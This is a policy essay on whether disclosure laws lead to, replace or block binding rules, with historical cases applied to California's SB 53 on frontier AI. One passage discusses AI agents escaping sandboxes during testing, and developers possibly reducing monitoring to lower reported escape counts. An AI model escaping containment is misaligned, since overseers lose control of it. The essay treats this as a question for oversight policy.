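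People can use disclosed information more easily when the measure is simple and comparable. Diners can easily compare a restaurant graded A with one graded B, but the Inventory's totals are harder to use because a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. With a simple measure, though, firms also know exactly what to improve, and they may find a cheaper way to improve it than the public intended. The measure has to track the real harm closely enough that it is difficult to game. Surgeons' death rates seemed to track the harm as closely as any measure could, but they left out patients who never had an operation.

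For disclosure to change what firms do, somebody also needs a reason and a way to respond to it. In the water case, customers cared strongly about the result and could reach their supplier. Applicants screened by hiring software also care strongly, but they cannot act on an audit they have never seen, and few can turn down a job because of one.

Disclosures need accuracy checks because firms have an obvious reason to make themselves look good. Without checks, even a familiar disclosure like the nutrition label can be inaccurate. According to Shen and colleagues, federal officials took random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A or C content. The two agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

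The most encouraging results also come from places where disclosure operated alongside binding rules. Massachusetts water suppliers had to meet legal limits on contaminants, and refineries had to meet limits on ordinary air pollution. These cases therefore suggest that disclosure can make firms take existing rules more seriously, but they are weak evidence that it can replace substantive rules.

### How far the comparison applies to frontier AI

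A failure to publish is easier to notice in frontier AI than in hiring software, because there are only a few large developers and they are well known. If one of them published no framework, journalists would notice within days. SB 53 also gives published promises legal force, which none of these older laws did, so a developer's lawyers could push it to change its behaviour even if no customer ever reads the framework.

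The law does not provide a common measure, as the earlier attempt to build a biological-weapons rule from its filings showed. It also lacks routine checks on accuracy, because the legislature removed the independent audits. A legislature could fill both gaps, but it would find it harder to change who suffers the harm and how often.

#### Harm to third parties

Customers have less personal reason to avoid a dangerous AI model than a dirty restaurant, because avoiding the model mostly protects other people. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause an attack that kills 10,000 people at random. The expected toll is one death, which is serious for society. But in a world of about 8 billion people, a customer's own chance of dying in the attack is about 1 in 8 billion. Even if she values her life at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth roughly a tenth of a cent to her.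 She would not give up a more useful model to avoid it, and might even prefer a model with weaker safeguards because it refuses fewer of her questions.

The Toxics Release Inventory is a better comparison for AI than restaurants are, because the pressure on polluting firms doesn't come mainly from customers. People who live beside a refinery breathe its emissions, but most of its petrol goes to drivers elsewhere, so any pressure on the refinery has to come from the press, investors, neighbours or government. AI developers face similar pressures. They also depend on a small number of skilled employees who can easily find another job. An engineer who learns from a published framework that her employer has dropped a safety promise may care much more than a customer would.

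Investors are a less reliable source of pressure. They would worry about a disaster that bankrupted the company, but they can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage and the responsible developer was worth $100 billion, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss. Disclosure can make them aware of the risk without giving them a financial reason to care about the rest of the damage.

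#### Harm that hardly ever happens

Ho and colleagues began studying restaurants because they wanted to run a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that hospital admissions for food poisoning were too rare and irregular for the trial to reliably detect even a 20% improvement. Los Angeles averaged only 213 salmonella admissions a year in the late 1990s, and a single outbreak could change the total dramatically.

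Catastrophic AI accidents are far rarer than that. If the chance of one were 2% a year and a disclosure law halved it to 1%, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise from about 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the law worked, even if it had halved the risk. Researchers would also have no comparison group like Orange County, because SB 53 began to apply to the leading American developers on the same day.

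A more frequent event could serve as a proxy for catastrophe, as breaches of bacteria limits do for disease outbreaks. Loss of control during testing is one candidate. OpenAI reported more than 80 such events to California's Attorney General, which would be enough to compare one year with the next. If every developer had to publish its rate of these events per thousand tests, customers and employees could compare companies, and a developer with a high rate would have a reason to improve its containment.

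A company that has to publish its count of escapes would also have a reason to look less hard for them. If Alder monitors its agents closely and records 40 escapes, while Birch barely monitors its own and records five, Birch will look eight times safer in the published figures. Alder could lower its count by fixing its sandbox or, more cheaply, by switching off some of its monitoring. Readers could use the figures to tell which company is safer only if someone outside both companies checked how each one looks for escapes.

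## When has disclosure led to binding rules?

A disclosure law that barely changes what firms do could still be worth passing if a binding rule follows. This has happened in several fields. The European Union made ships report their carbon emissions and later charged for those emissions. The US government required food labels to list artificial trans fat before it acted to remove the fat from food. It also published the first national figures on toxic air pollution shortly before Congress set strict limits. Laws that made companies report on slavery in their supply chains came before laws that made them look for and address abuses.

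Disclosure did not necessarily cause the binding rules that followed it. Legislators might have used the disclosed data to write a rule, for example to set a limit or calculate a charge. Voters and legislators might also have decided that a rule was needed because of the data. If neither happened, something else probably led to the rule.

### Shipping emissions in the European Union

The EU set a deadline for international action on greenhouse gases from ships. When the deadline passed without enough action, the EU started with monitoring. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation COM 2013 480* (2013) explains that nobody knew exactly how much carbon dioxide came from ships serving European ports, and calls a monitoring system "a prerequisite for any market-based measure or efficiency standard". In Regulation 2015/757, the European Union (2015) described monitoring as the "first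 step of a staged approach" to including shipping in its climate commitments.

Large ships that call at European ports have had to monitor and report their emissions since 1 January 2018, according to the European Commission's *Reducing emissions from the shipping sector* (2025). Independent verifiers check the figures, according to *MRV Regulation*, a page from the EU's maritime safety agency (EMSA). In the first year, ships reported about 138 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, close to 4% of the EU's total.

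The EU adopted a carbon price for shipping on 16 May 2023, eight years after the monitoring law. Shipping companies must obtain an allowance for each tonne of emissions they have to pay for and hand it over to the authorities. According to the European Commission, companies pay for 40% of their 2024 emissions, 70% of their 2025 emissions and all of their emissions from 2026.

Suppose a ferry between two EU ports emits 10,000 tonnes a year and an allowance costs €70. Its owner owes €280,000 for 2024, €490,000 for 2025 and €700,000 for 2026. The authorities need the ferry's emissions report to calculate each bill. The owner could save €70,000 in 2026 by under-reporting emissions by a tenth, so it matters that the EU had independent verifiers from the beginning.

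Here the disclosed data became part of the binding rule, but the EU decided to charge ships for other reasons. Power stations and factories in the EU had been paying for carbon since 2005. In 2021 the Commission proposed adding shipping as part of a package to cut the EU's emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030. The EU would probably have passed much the same law whether ships had reported 100 million tonnes in the first year or 180 million. Monitoring made the carbon price workable, but there is little sign that the figures changed many legislators' minds.

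The EU has since repeated this sequence for methane and nitrous oxide. Ships began reporting their emissions of both gases in 2024, and the carbon price covers them from 2026.

### Toxic air pollution in the United States

The Clean Air Act of 1970 already told the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants, with an "ample margin of safety" for public health. Over the next twenty years the agency listed only eight pollutants and regulated seven. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, gave several reasons. Many people thought these chemicals mainly endangered factory workers, whom other laws protected. Some environmental groups also argued that an ample margin of safety meant zero emissions of anything that causes cancer, which would have closed major industries. In 1987 a court rejected that reading but ruled that the EPA must ignore cost when deciding how much pollution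 was safe.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure* calls it a "low-profile provision" of a law about chemical emergencies. But the journalist Cristine Russell reported that Senator Frank Lautenberg, who helped write the law, hoped the inventory would push Congress to pass strong new rules on toxic air pollution.

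Campaigners used the first figures almost immediately. In *Danger Downwind*, a report for the National Wildlife Federation dated 22 March 1989, Poje, Dean and Burke (1989) compared the billions of pounds of chemicals factories had released with the seven pollutants the EPA regulated. Only one of the seven, benzene, was among the 25 chemicals factories released in the largest amounts. The report called for a new law with a long list of pollutants, technology standards and an independent board to investigate chemical accidents.

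On 12 April 1989, the EPA announced that factories had released 2.7 billion pounds of listed chemicals into the air in 1987 (EPA, 1989). Its head, William Reilly, said, "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act." Six days later a senator introduced a bill to control about 200 toxic pollutants, and President George H. W. Bush proposed his own clean air plan in June (Wallenberg, 1991, *Great Expectations*). Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments in November 1990, four years after Congress created the Inventory and nineteen months after the EPA announced the first results.

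#### Would Congress have acted anyway?

Congress had started work on toxic air pollution before it had the disclosure data, so the disclosure law may not have led directly to the binding one. Bosse (2018) records in *George J. Mitchell* that a Senate subcommittee approved rules on toxic air pollutants in July 1987, almost a year before factories had to file their first reports. The full committee approved a wider clean air bill that October by 14 votes to 2, but the bill failed.

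Bosse credits two political changes with reviving the bill. By 1989, Bush, who had campaigned as a friend of the environment, had replaced Ronald Reagan, whose administration had resisted new clean air laws. George Mitchell, who had spent years pushing for limits on acid rain, had become Senate majority leader. The rules on toxic pollutants also passed as part of a much larger law that many legislators wanted because of acid rain and smog.

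Congress also got some emissions figures without a permanent disclosure law, by surveying chemical companies. The survey listed one plant in West Virginia as emitting 499 tons a year of acrylonitrile, a potent carcinogen (Los Angeles Times, March 1985).

Still, Garrett and Winner thought the Inventory mattered because it publicised the extent of the pollution for the first time and increased public pressure for regulation. The EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* also cites the 2.7 billion pounds as evidence that the problem was widespread. Congress would probably have passed a clean air law without the Inventory, but the law's section on toxic pollutants might have been weaker.

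#### Writing a rule without knowing the risk

Legislators could not learn from the Inventory how much pollution was safe. At the announcement in April 1989, Reilly said that "release does not equal exposure" and explained that the figures did not show how concentrated the chemicals were in any place or how many people breathed them. A plant with a tall chimney in a desert might release more of a chemical than a plant beside a school and harm fewer people.

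Congress largely avoided this problem in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants in the law and told the EPA to base limits on what the cleanest plants already achieved. For existing plants, each limit had to be at least as strict as the average among the best-performing 12% of plants of the same kind. Suppose 100 factories make a solvent and the twelve cleanest capture 94% of their fumes on average. All 100 then have to capture at least 94%, and the EPA can set that figure without estimating how many cancers the fumes cause. The EPA would later have to check whether people near the plants still faced too much risk.

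A legislator who cannot link an AI model's test score to a real harm could use the same method and require every developer to match the best safeguards in the industry, which would be stricter than making common practice the minimum. But regulators would need a performance measure to rank firms, and SB 53 does not provide one. The method also works less well in a small industry. For groups of fewer than 30 plants, Congress set the minimum at the average of the best five. If there were only seven frontier developers, the best five would be most of the industry, and the minimum would be close to ordinary practice.

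The Inventory may have helped with one provision of the 1990 law. Plants that quickly cut their emissions by 90% from 1987 levels could get six extra years to meet the new limits, and 1987 was the first year the Inventory covered. Many plants had therefore already reported a starting figure, although some of the figures were poor. The EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990) estimated that up to a third of the plants required to report were not doing so.

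### Artificial trans fat

Artificial trans fat raises the risk of heart disease. Most of it comes from partially hydrogenated oils, which are vegetable oils treated with hydrogen to make them more solid and longer-lasting. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers to list the amount of trans fat on nutrition labels from 2006. In 2015 it decided that manufacturers could no longer add these oils to food without its approval. They had until 18 June 2018 to comply, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Announces Final Determination that Partially Hydrogenated Oils are Not GRAS*.

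Most of the fall in trans fat consumption came before the binding rule. According to Mondaq's *FDA makes final determination on partially hydrogenated oils*, the FDA estimated that consumption fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012, and credited the labels and the new recipes that companies adopted in response. The law firm Mintz (2015) also listed medical advice from the Institute of Medicine, local bans and greater public awareness as causes.

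Manufacturers could also print "0 grams" of trans fat on the label if a serving contained less than 0.5 grams, according to Supermarket Perimeter's *F.D.A. finalizes ban on partially hydrogenated oils*. If a serving was one biscuit with 0.4 grams, someone who ate five would get 2 grams from a packet labelled "0 grams". To know the biscuits contained any, she would have to look for partially hydrogenated oil in the ingredients list.

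#### What the FDA relied on

The FDA based the rule on medical research and did not need label data to write it. Under American law, a company can use an ingredient without approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. The FDA (2015) concluded from scientific evidence and the findings of expert panels that experts no longer agreed that these oils were safe. An FDA letter about its provisional 2013 decision describes similar grounds.

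The labels probably helped by making the rule cheaper for companies to follow. By 2015 most companies had already found other oils, so people were eating only about a fifth as much trans fat as in 2003. Companies that had paid to change their recipes also had little reason to defend competitors that had not. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group, said it was pleased with the FDA's approach and had no problem with the three-year deadline. It might have fought much harder in 2003, when removing trans fat would have meant changing far more products.

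The FDA also already had the power to act without a new law from Congress, and outsiders could put legal pressure on it. Fred Kummerow, a biochemist who had studied trans fat since the 1950s, petitioned for a ban in 2009 and sued the agency in August 2013 because it had not answered. The FDA published its provisional decision three months later.

#### Places that did not wait

In 2003, the year the FDA issued its labelling rule, Denmark limited artificial trans fat to 2% of the fat or oil in food, without first trying national labelling. Both countries had access to the medical evidence, and the Danish government considered it strong enough for a limit.

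New York City's Board of Health restricted artificial trans fat in restaurants in December 2006, after the national labels had appeared. Those labels did not cover restaurant meals. In 2005 the city had asked restaurants to stop using artificial trans fat voluntarily, but about half still used it after the campaign, roughly the same share as before. By late 2008, after the restriction, fewer than 2% of restaurants were using it.

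These examples count against the idea that disclosure had to come first. They also suggest that legislators can learn what a binding rule would cost by looking at a similar rule elsewhere. New York's restaurants showed that thousands of kitchens could stop using an ingredient within about two years, which labels could not have shown.

The delay also harmed public health. Even after consumption had fallen sharply, the FDA's *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils (Removing Trans Fat)* stated that removing the oils could prevent thousands of heart attacks and deaths each year. The FDA could have required their removal in 2003 and set a long deadline for compliance. Such a deadline would have addressed the argument, which defenders of labelling could make, that the United States is much larger than Denmark and its food companies needed time to find enough replacement oils.

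### Slavery and other abuses in supply chains

California passed its Transparency in Supply Chains Act in 2010. Since 2012, retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide sales of over $100 million have had to disclose "to what extent, if any," they check their suppliers for slavery and human trafficking. A company can comply by stating that it does no checks. The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 created a similar duty for businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million, and it also allows a company to report that it has taken no steps.

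France went further in 2017 with its duty of vigilance law, which requires very large companies to write, publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, including harm by many of their suppliers. Like SB 53, it makes a company follow its own plan. But the measures in the plan must be reasonable and adequate, and a judge can order a company to improve them. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal group La Poste to improve its plan, partly because the plan described the risks too generally, and a French judge could order Birch to do the same.

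The French law did not grow out of companies' disclosures in California or Britain. French legislators introduced the first version in 2013, two years before the British act. They were responding largely to the collapse that April of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh where workers made clothes for Western brands. More than 1,100 people died. Much of the law's approach came from principles the United Nations endorsed in 2011, which ask companies to identify, prevent and account for harm to human rights.

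Weak disclosure played some part in the EU's decision to adopt a binding due-diligence directive in 2024. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that only about a third of the businesses it surveyed checked their operations and suppliers for all kinds of harm to human rights and the environment. The Commission argued that voluntary action and reporting duties had not done enough. Supporters of disclosure can count this as a kind of success, because a law that produced vague reports helped make the case for a stronger one. But the directive came fourteen years after California's act, and neither California nor the UK had adopted a general due-diligence duty of its own by then.

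#### The cutbacks

The EU weakened its directive before any company had to comply with it. In April 2025 it delayed the first deadlines by a year, as White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* describes. In February 2026 it reduced the number of companies covered. The 2024 version would have applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* gives the new thresholds as 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Companies now have until 26 July 2029 to comply, according to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*. If that date holds, it will come nineteen years after California's act.

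The same package cut back the EU's main disclosure law on companies' social and environmental effects. According to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026), that law now covers only businesses with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Companies also have wider rights to withhold information. Legislators cut the disclosure duty and the binding duty together in this case, although people sometimes defend disclosure as the part of a programme that will survive a loss of political support.

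The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which campaigns for stronger rules, called the changes a "massive rollback" but still considered the directive a landmark. The largest companies will have to look for abuses among their suppliers and act on them, which no disclosure law had required.

### What the data contributed

| Case | Disclosure law | Binding rule | Did legislators or officials use the data to write the rule? | Did disclosure build support for the rule? | What else pushed it through |
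|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU shipping | 2015 | 2023 | Yes, to calculate each ship's bill | Not much | An existing carbon market, the EU's 2030 target, slow international talks |
| Toxic air pollution | 1986 | 1990 | Hardly | Yes, by increasing public pressure | A new president and Senate leader, concern about acid rain |
| Trans fat | 2003 | 2015 | No | Probably, by making the rule cheaper | Medical research, local bans, petitions and a lawsuit |
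| Supply chains | 2010 (California) and 2015 (UK) | 2017 (France) and 2024 (EU) | No | A little, because the reports were weak | The Rana Plaza disaster, UN principles, campaigning |

Dario Amodei's version of the stepping-stone argument works only if the data both persuades legislators to act and helps them target the new rules. The disclosed data did not clearly do both in any of these cases. The EU used emissions reports to work out how much to charge each ship, but it was already planning to go beyond monitoring before any ship had reported. The figures on toxic releases alarmed the public, but the EPA could not use them to determine what limit to set.

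The trans fat labels changed what companies did, which made a later ban less costly and easier to accept. This effect is often missing from the stepping-stone argument. SB 53 could work the same way if it led most developers to adopt some safeguard, such as testing by outside laboratories, before a legislature required it. A seemingly modest effect on firms could then make the next law much easier to pass.

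### The disclosure laws that led nowhere

These four cases are well known partly because a binding rule followed. Many other disclosure duties, including most of the hundreds that Ben-Shahar and Schneider counted, have probably stayed in force without leading to one, and few people write histories of them. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often disclosure leads to binding rules.

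Suppose legislatures have passed 200 disclosure laws, and binding rules followed 20 of them, or 10%. Writers on the subject hear about 16 of those 20 but only nine of the other 180. Of the 25 laws they know about, 16 led to binding rules, so the success rate appears to be 64%. In the earlier worked example, a government should start with disclosure instead of a crude safety rule only if the chance of a precise rule later is above about 54%. A government that relied on the apparent rate would therefore choose disclosure first, even though the true rate is too low to justify it.

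Even the true rate would not be enough to show that disclosure helps, because researchers would also need to know how often legislatures pass binding rules without it, as Denmark did. If the true rate were 10%, and legislatures also passed binding rules on 10% of similar problems where they had never required disclosure, the disclosure laws would seem to have made no difference. If the rate without disclosure were 4%, disclosure would seem to have more than doubled the chance of binding rules.

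The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because legislatures do not choose at random where to require disclosure. They may require it for problems that already worry the public, which are more likely to get a binding rule anyway. Or they may choose it because a powerful industry has blocked anything stronger and is likely to block the next attempt too. When the EU required reporting on ships' emissions, it already planned to go further, and that plan helped to cause both the reporting rule and the later carbon price.

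### Planned and accidental sequences

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, argue that governments can choose early climate policies that remove obstacles to stricter ones later. They group the obstacles into high costs, opposition from those who would lose, weak public institutions, and the fear that other places will benefit without doing their share. Their main examples are Germany and California. Germany guaranteed generous prices for renewable electricity, which helped make solar panels cheaper and created an industry that wanted the policy to continue.

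In these terms, a disclosure law helps if it removes an obstacle that is actually blocking the binding rule. The EU's monitoring law removed an institutional obstacle by creating the reports and verifiers that a carbon price needed. Trans fat labels reduced the cost of a ban and the number of companies with a reason to oppose it. California's supply-chain act did little about any of the four obstacles, because companies could comply without changing anything or giving officials a usable figure.

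The early policies that Pahle and colleagues describe were often subsidies and standards, which create businesses that gain from stricter rules. Disclosure laws create fewer business supporters. The most likely are firms that perform well on the published measure and firms paid to check the disclosures. If the legislature had kept SB 53's yearly audits, the law might have gained support from auditors, who would have had a commercial interest in keeping and extending it.

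A government that plans to follow disclosure with binding rules can also collect the data those rules will need from the start. The EU knew that it might charge ships for each tonne of emissions, so it required every large ship to report a verified tonnage of emissions. By contrast, the Toxics Release Inventory came out of a law about emergencies and the public's right to know. It measured pounds of chemicals released, which was enough to alarm people, but officials couldn't determine from it who was at risk.

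But if legislators announce that a disclosure law is the first step toward stricter rules, companies that would oppose those rules have a reason to fight the disclosure law too. An unplanned sequence may start more easily because its opponents do not see where it will lead. Chemical companies might have fought the Inventory much harder in 1986 if they had known that campaigners would soon use it to demand controls on almost 200 pollutants.

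## When has disclosure replaced or blocked binding rules?

Companies have a reason to support a disclosure law if they expect it to replace stricter rules. In 1965 American tobacco companies lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The law that required it stopped states and federal agencies from demanding a stronger one, and the FDA did not get authority over cigarettes until 2009.

Some of the clearest warnings about this danger come from people who favour disclosure. In the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures AI companies' openness, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) wrote that "transparency is not a viable alternative to substantive change". They observed that some interest groups and policymakers were promoting transparency as "light-touch" regulation, under which companies would share information without having to change their practices.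 They also warned that companies might use transparency to protect themselves from broader regulation.

Under their own scoring system, for example, a developer that discloses paying data workers one cent an hour earns a point for openness about wages, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it earns nothing. Still, the same paper urged legislators to make transparency a top priority. It also accepted that disclosure might suit many issues better than substantive rules while the industry was young, because strict rules could hurt small and open developers most. Two years before he and his colleagues recommended disclosure in the California Report, Rishi Bommasani had therefore seen the risk that it could replace substantive rules.

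### Four ways a disclosure law can get in the way

The argument that disclosure laws replace or block binding rules combines several claims that need different evidence. Voters might worry less because they think someone is dealing with the problem. Companies might back a weak law to stop a stronger one. The disclosure law itself might forbid stricter rules, or legislators might move on to other subjects.

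| How the law gets in the way | What an observer would see | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency among the public | Support for a stricter rule falls among people who learn of the disclosure law, but not among others | Public interest in the subject fades anyway |
| Industry strategy | Companies support the weak law while a stronger one has a real chance of passing | Companies support a law that costs them little because they already comply |
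| Pre-emption | The statute bars stricter rules, and courts strike some down | Courts strike down a rule for an unrelated reason |
| Closure in the legislature | Bills and hearings become rarer, and legislators cite the existing law when they reject a new one | Legislators who would have voted no anyway use the law as an excuse |

Pre-emption is the easiest of these to detect because anyone can read the statute. Industry strategy is harder to detect, since companies rarely say that they are supporting one law to avoid another.

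#### When a company gains from a weak law

Suppose a strict safety rule would cost a developer $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing, for an expected cost of $40 million. A disclosure law would cost $5 million and reduce the chance of the strict rule passing to 10%. The developer's total expected cost would then be $15 million, so it should support the disclosure law. If the disclosure law left the chance of the strict rule at 40%, the total would be $45 million and the developer should oppose it.

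In general, supporting the weak law is worthwhile if its cost is less than (*p* − *q*) × *C*, where *C* is the cost of the strict rule, *p* is its chance of passing without the weak law and *q* is its chance with it. Egorov and Harstad (2017) reached a related conclusion about voluntary measures in a formal model of companies, activists and regulators. Where a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to avoid public regulation, which benefits the companies and harms the activists. The option of self-regulation also saves administrative costs but causes delays.

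The calculation may explain why OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, even if they thought it could help block stricter rules. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, so they may have thought a strict rule had little chance. If *p* is only 4% in the example, removing the threat entirely is worth $4 million, less than the disclosure law costs. Their opposition is therefore weak evidence of how they would use the law once a stricter rule looked likely. Anthropic's support is also weak evidence of strategy, since it already published a safety policy and would have had less to change than a company that did not.

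### Cigarette warnings

The evidence against cigarettes was already strong when Congress acted. The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, cites a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer.

That June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, issued a rule that would have made cigarette companies warn on packs and in advertisements that smoking could cause death from cancer and other diseases. Some states were considering their own warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the companies fought such proposals and lobbied for a one-line warning instead.

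Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in July 1965. The act required each pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1966. It barred federal, state and local authorities from requiring any other health statement on the pack. Until July 1969, it also barred them from requiring a health warning in advertisements, and the FTC's rule never took effect.

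The FTC's rule also required disclosure, so in 1965 Congress replaced a strong disclosure duty with a weak one. Most of the act's harm to substantive rules came later.

#### More reports, more labels

Like SB 53, the 1965 act required regular reports to the legislature. The FTC and the federal health department had to report every year on cigarette labelling, advertising and health, and to recommend new laws. The FTC used its reports to ask for a blunter warning.

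Congress mostly responded with new labels. An act that President Nixon signed in April 1970 required cigarette packs to state that the Surgeon General had determined that smoking "is dangerous to your health". A 1984 law introduced four rotating warnings, some naming particular diseases. So the reports helped improve disclosure, but for decades they did not lead to limits on what companies could put in a cigarette. During the 1970s Congress also exempted tobacco from its new laws on toxic chemicals and dangerous consumer products.

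Congress did pass one important binding rule, a ban on cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. But the same act also widened federal pre-emption, so states could no longer restrict cigarette advertising or promotion on health grounds. In 2001, 36 years after the first labelling law, the Supreme Court relied on the pre-emption clause to strike down Massachusetts limits on outdoor cigarette advertisements near schools and playgrounds.

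#### The warning as a defence

When smokers sued, tobacco companies could argue that the warnings on cigarette packs had informed them of the danger. Rose Cipollone, who started smoking in 1942, sued three tobacco companies in 1983 after developing lung cancer. She died the next year, and her family continued the case. At the 1988 trial, the jury could consider the companies' failure to warn her only for the years before 1966, because the courts had already ruled that federal law barred such claims for the years when packs carried a warning. The jury found that one company had failed to warn her but held her 80% responsible for her illness, so the family won nothing on that claim. It awarded her husband $400,000 on a separate claim, but an appeals court overturned the award.

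In 1992 the Supreme Court slightly expanded smokers' ability to sue. They could not argue that advertisements published after the 1969 act took effect should have contained better warnings, but they could sue a company for deliberately deceiving them.

State governments had more success because the warning was a poor defence against them. They sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, and the companies could not argue that a state had chosen to smoke despite the warning. Bommasani and colleagues describe the 1998 settlement between 52 attorneys general from states and territories and the four largest companies. The companies were expected to pay between $200 billion and $240 billion over the first 25 years, and they accepted limits on their marketing, including a ban on cartoon characters. The lawsuits thus produced binding restrictions that the labelling laws had stopped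 states from imposing directly.

An AI developer might try a similar defence by arguing that its customers knew about the risks described in its published framework. That would be much less convincing if the victim had never used the model, as would be true of most people harmed by a biological attack. SB 53 has also not stopped Attorney General Bonta from suing OpenAI under older laws.

#### The wait for the FDA

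In 1996 the FDA used its existing powers over drugs and medical devices to issue rules against selling and marketing cigarettes to children. The tobacco industry sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority noted that Congress had passed six laws specifically about tobacco and health since 1965, beginning with the labelling act. It concluded that Congress had created its own system for tobacco and had not meant the FDA to have authority over it.

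The 1965 act did not mention the FDA's powers over drugs, yet judges treated it as part of the reason the agency could not use them to regulate cigarettes. This is the best evidence from the cigarette case that a disclosure law can block binding rules. Congress did not give the FDA authority over cigarettes until June 2009. The agency could then limit ingredients, reduce nicotine (though not to zero), and review new products before companies sold them.

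The labelling laws did not cause all of the 44-year delay. Tobacco companies had plenty of money and powerful allies in Congress, especially from tobacco-growing states, and would probably have fought hard against FDA control even without warning labels. Congress could also have overruled the Supreme Court in 2000, but it took another nine years to do so.

Meanwhile, many states adopted other binding rules that the pre-emption clauses did not block, taxing cigarettes and banning smoking in workplaces and restaurants. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 21% in 2009. Bommasani and colleagues argue that stronger warnings would have reduced smoking further, which is plausible, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

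### Dietary supplements

In the early 1990s the FDA wanted tighter control over dietary supplements such as vitamins and herbs. It could treat some of their ingredients as food additives, which manufacturers had to show were safe before using them. Supplement companies and many of their customers campaigned against the FDA's plans.

Congress sided with them in the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, which exempted supplement ingredients from the rules on food additives. To remove a supplement from the market as unsafe, the FDA generally has to show that the product poses a significant or unreasonable risk when used as the label directs. Companies must notify the FDA 75 days before selling a supplement with certain new ingredients, but do not need its approval.

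Customers got a label instead of approval. Suppose one company sells a pill to treat arthritis and another sells a pill that "supports healthy joints". The first pill is a drug, so its maker must show in clinical trials that it is safe and effective. The second company must have some support for its claim, notify the FDA within 30 days of first selling the pill with that claim, and print a disclaimer that the claim "has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease. Someone with sore knees might easily buy either pill for the same reason.

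In 1997 the FDA proposed limiting the dose of ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight, and requiring warnings. It withdrew most of the proposal in 2000 after criticism of its evidence. One manufacturer, Metabolife, had records of more than 14,000 customer calls about health problems but did not hand them over until 2002. After a 23-year-old baseball player died in February 2003, the FDA moved to ban supplements containing ephedra, and the ban took effect in April 2004. A manufacturer challenged the ban and won in 2005, but an appeal court restored it in 2006.

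The FDA therefore took seven years to get from its first proposal to a ban on one type of ingredient, and another two to secure the ban in court. In December 2006 Congress required supplement companies to report serious injuries to the agency. A reporting duty in 1994 could have given the FDA much of the evidence it lacked in 2000. The 1994 labels informed customers but gave officials almost no evidence they could use to prove a risk. SB 53 does better because it requires incident reporting, though that requirement missed the July 2026 hack.

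#### The clauses around the label

Congress put the cigarette warning and the supplement disclaimer in laws that also had separate clauses taking power away from regulators. The warning and the disclaimer did not block stricter rules by themselves. Congress could have required the same cigarette warning and left the FTC free to demand more, or required the same disclaimer and kept supplements under the food-additive rules.

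The industries may have accepted the labels only because of those clauses, and the labels gave Congress something to show worried voters. A defender of disclosure can fairly blame the clauses instead of the labels, but if the two were part of one bargain, judging the labels separately makes disclosure look safer than it was.

SB 53 displaced much less regulation than the 1965 act. California had no safety rule for frontier models for it to replace. The law pre-empts some city and county rules but leaves the state legislature free to pass something stronger. A federal disclosure law that overrode state safety rules would be much more like the 1965 act.

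### Does a mild measure reduce support for a strong one?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Fordham University tested complacency directly in six experiments, published in 2019, on climate policy rather than disclosure laws. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a "nudge" (a small change that steers people's choices without forcing them) that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

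In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined they were policymakers. Half could either pass the carbon tax or do nothing, and 70% of them passed it. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Only 55% of them chose the tax, alone or with the nudge, although the experiment had no penalty for choosing both.

The later experiments changed the description of the tax, the type of nudge, the order of the questions or the people who answered. These are the results for the carbon tax:

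| Experiment | People compared | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the original design | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the cost of the tax stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Cost stressed, new participants | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Cost stressed, nudge about retirement savings | 400 | 44% | 44% |
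| Participants decide on one policy, then the other | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Same, with graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Same, with a new group of online participants | 379 | 70% | 60% |

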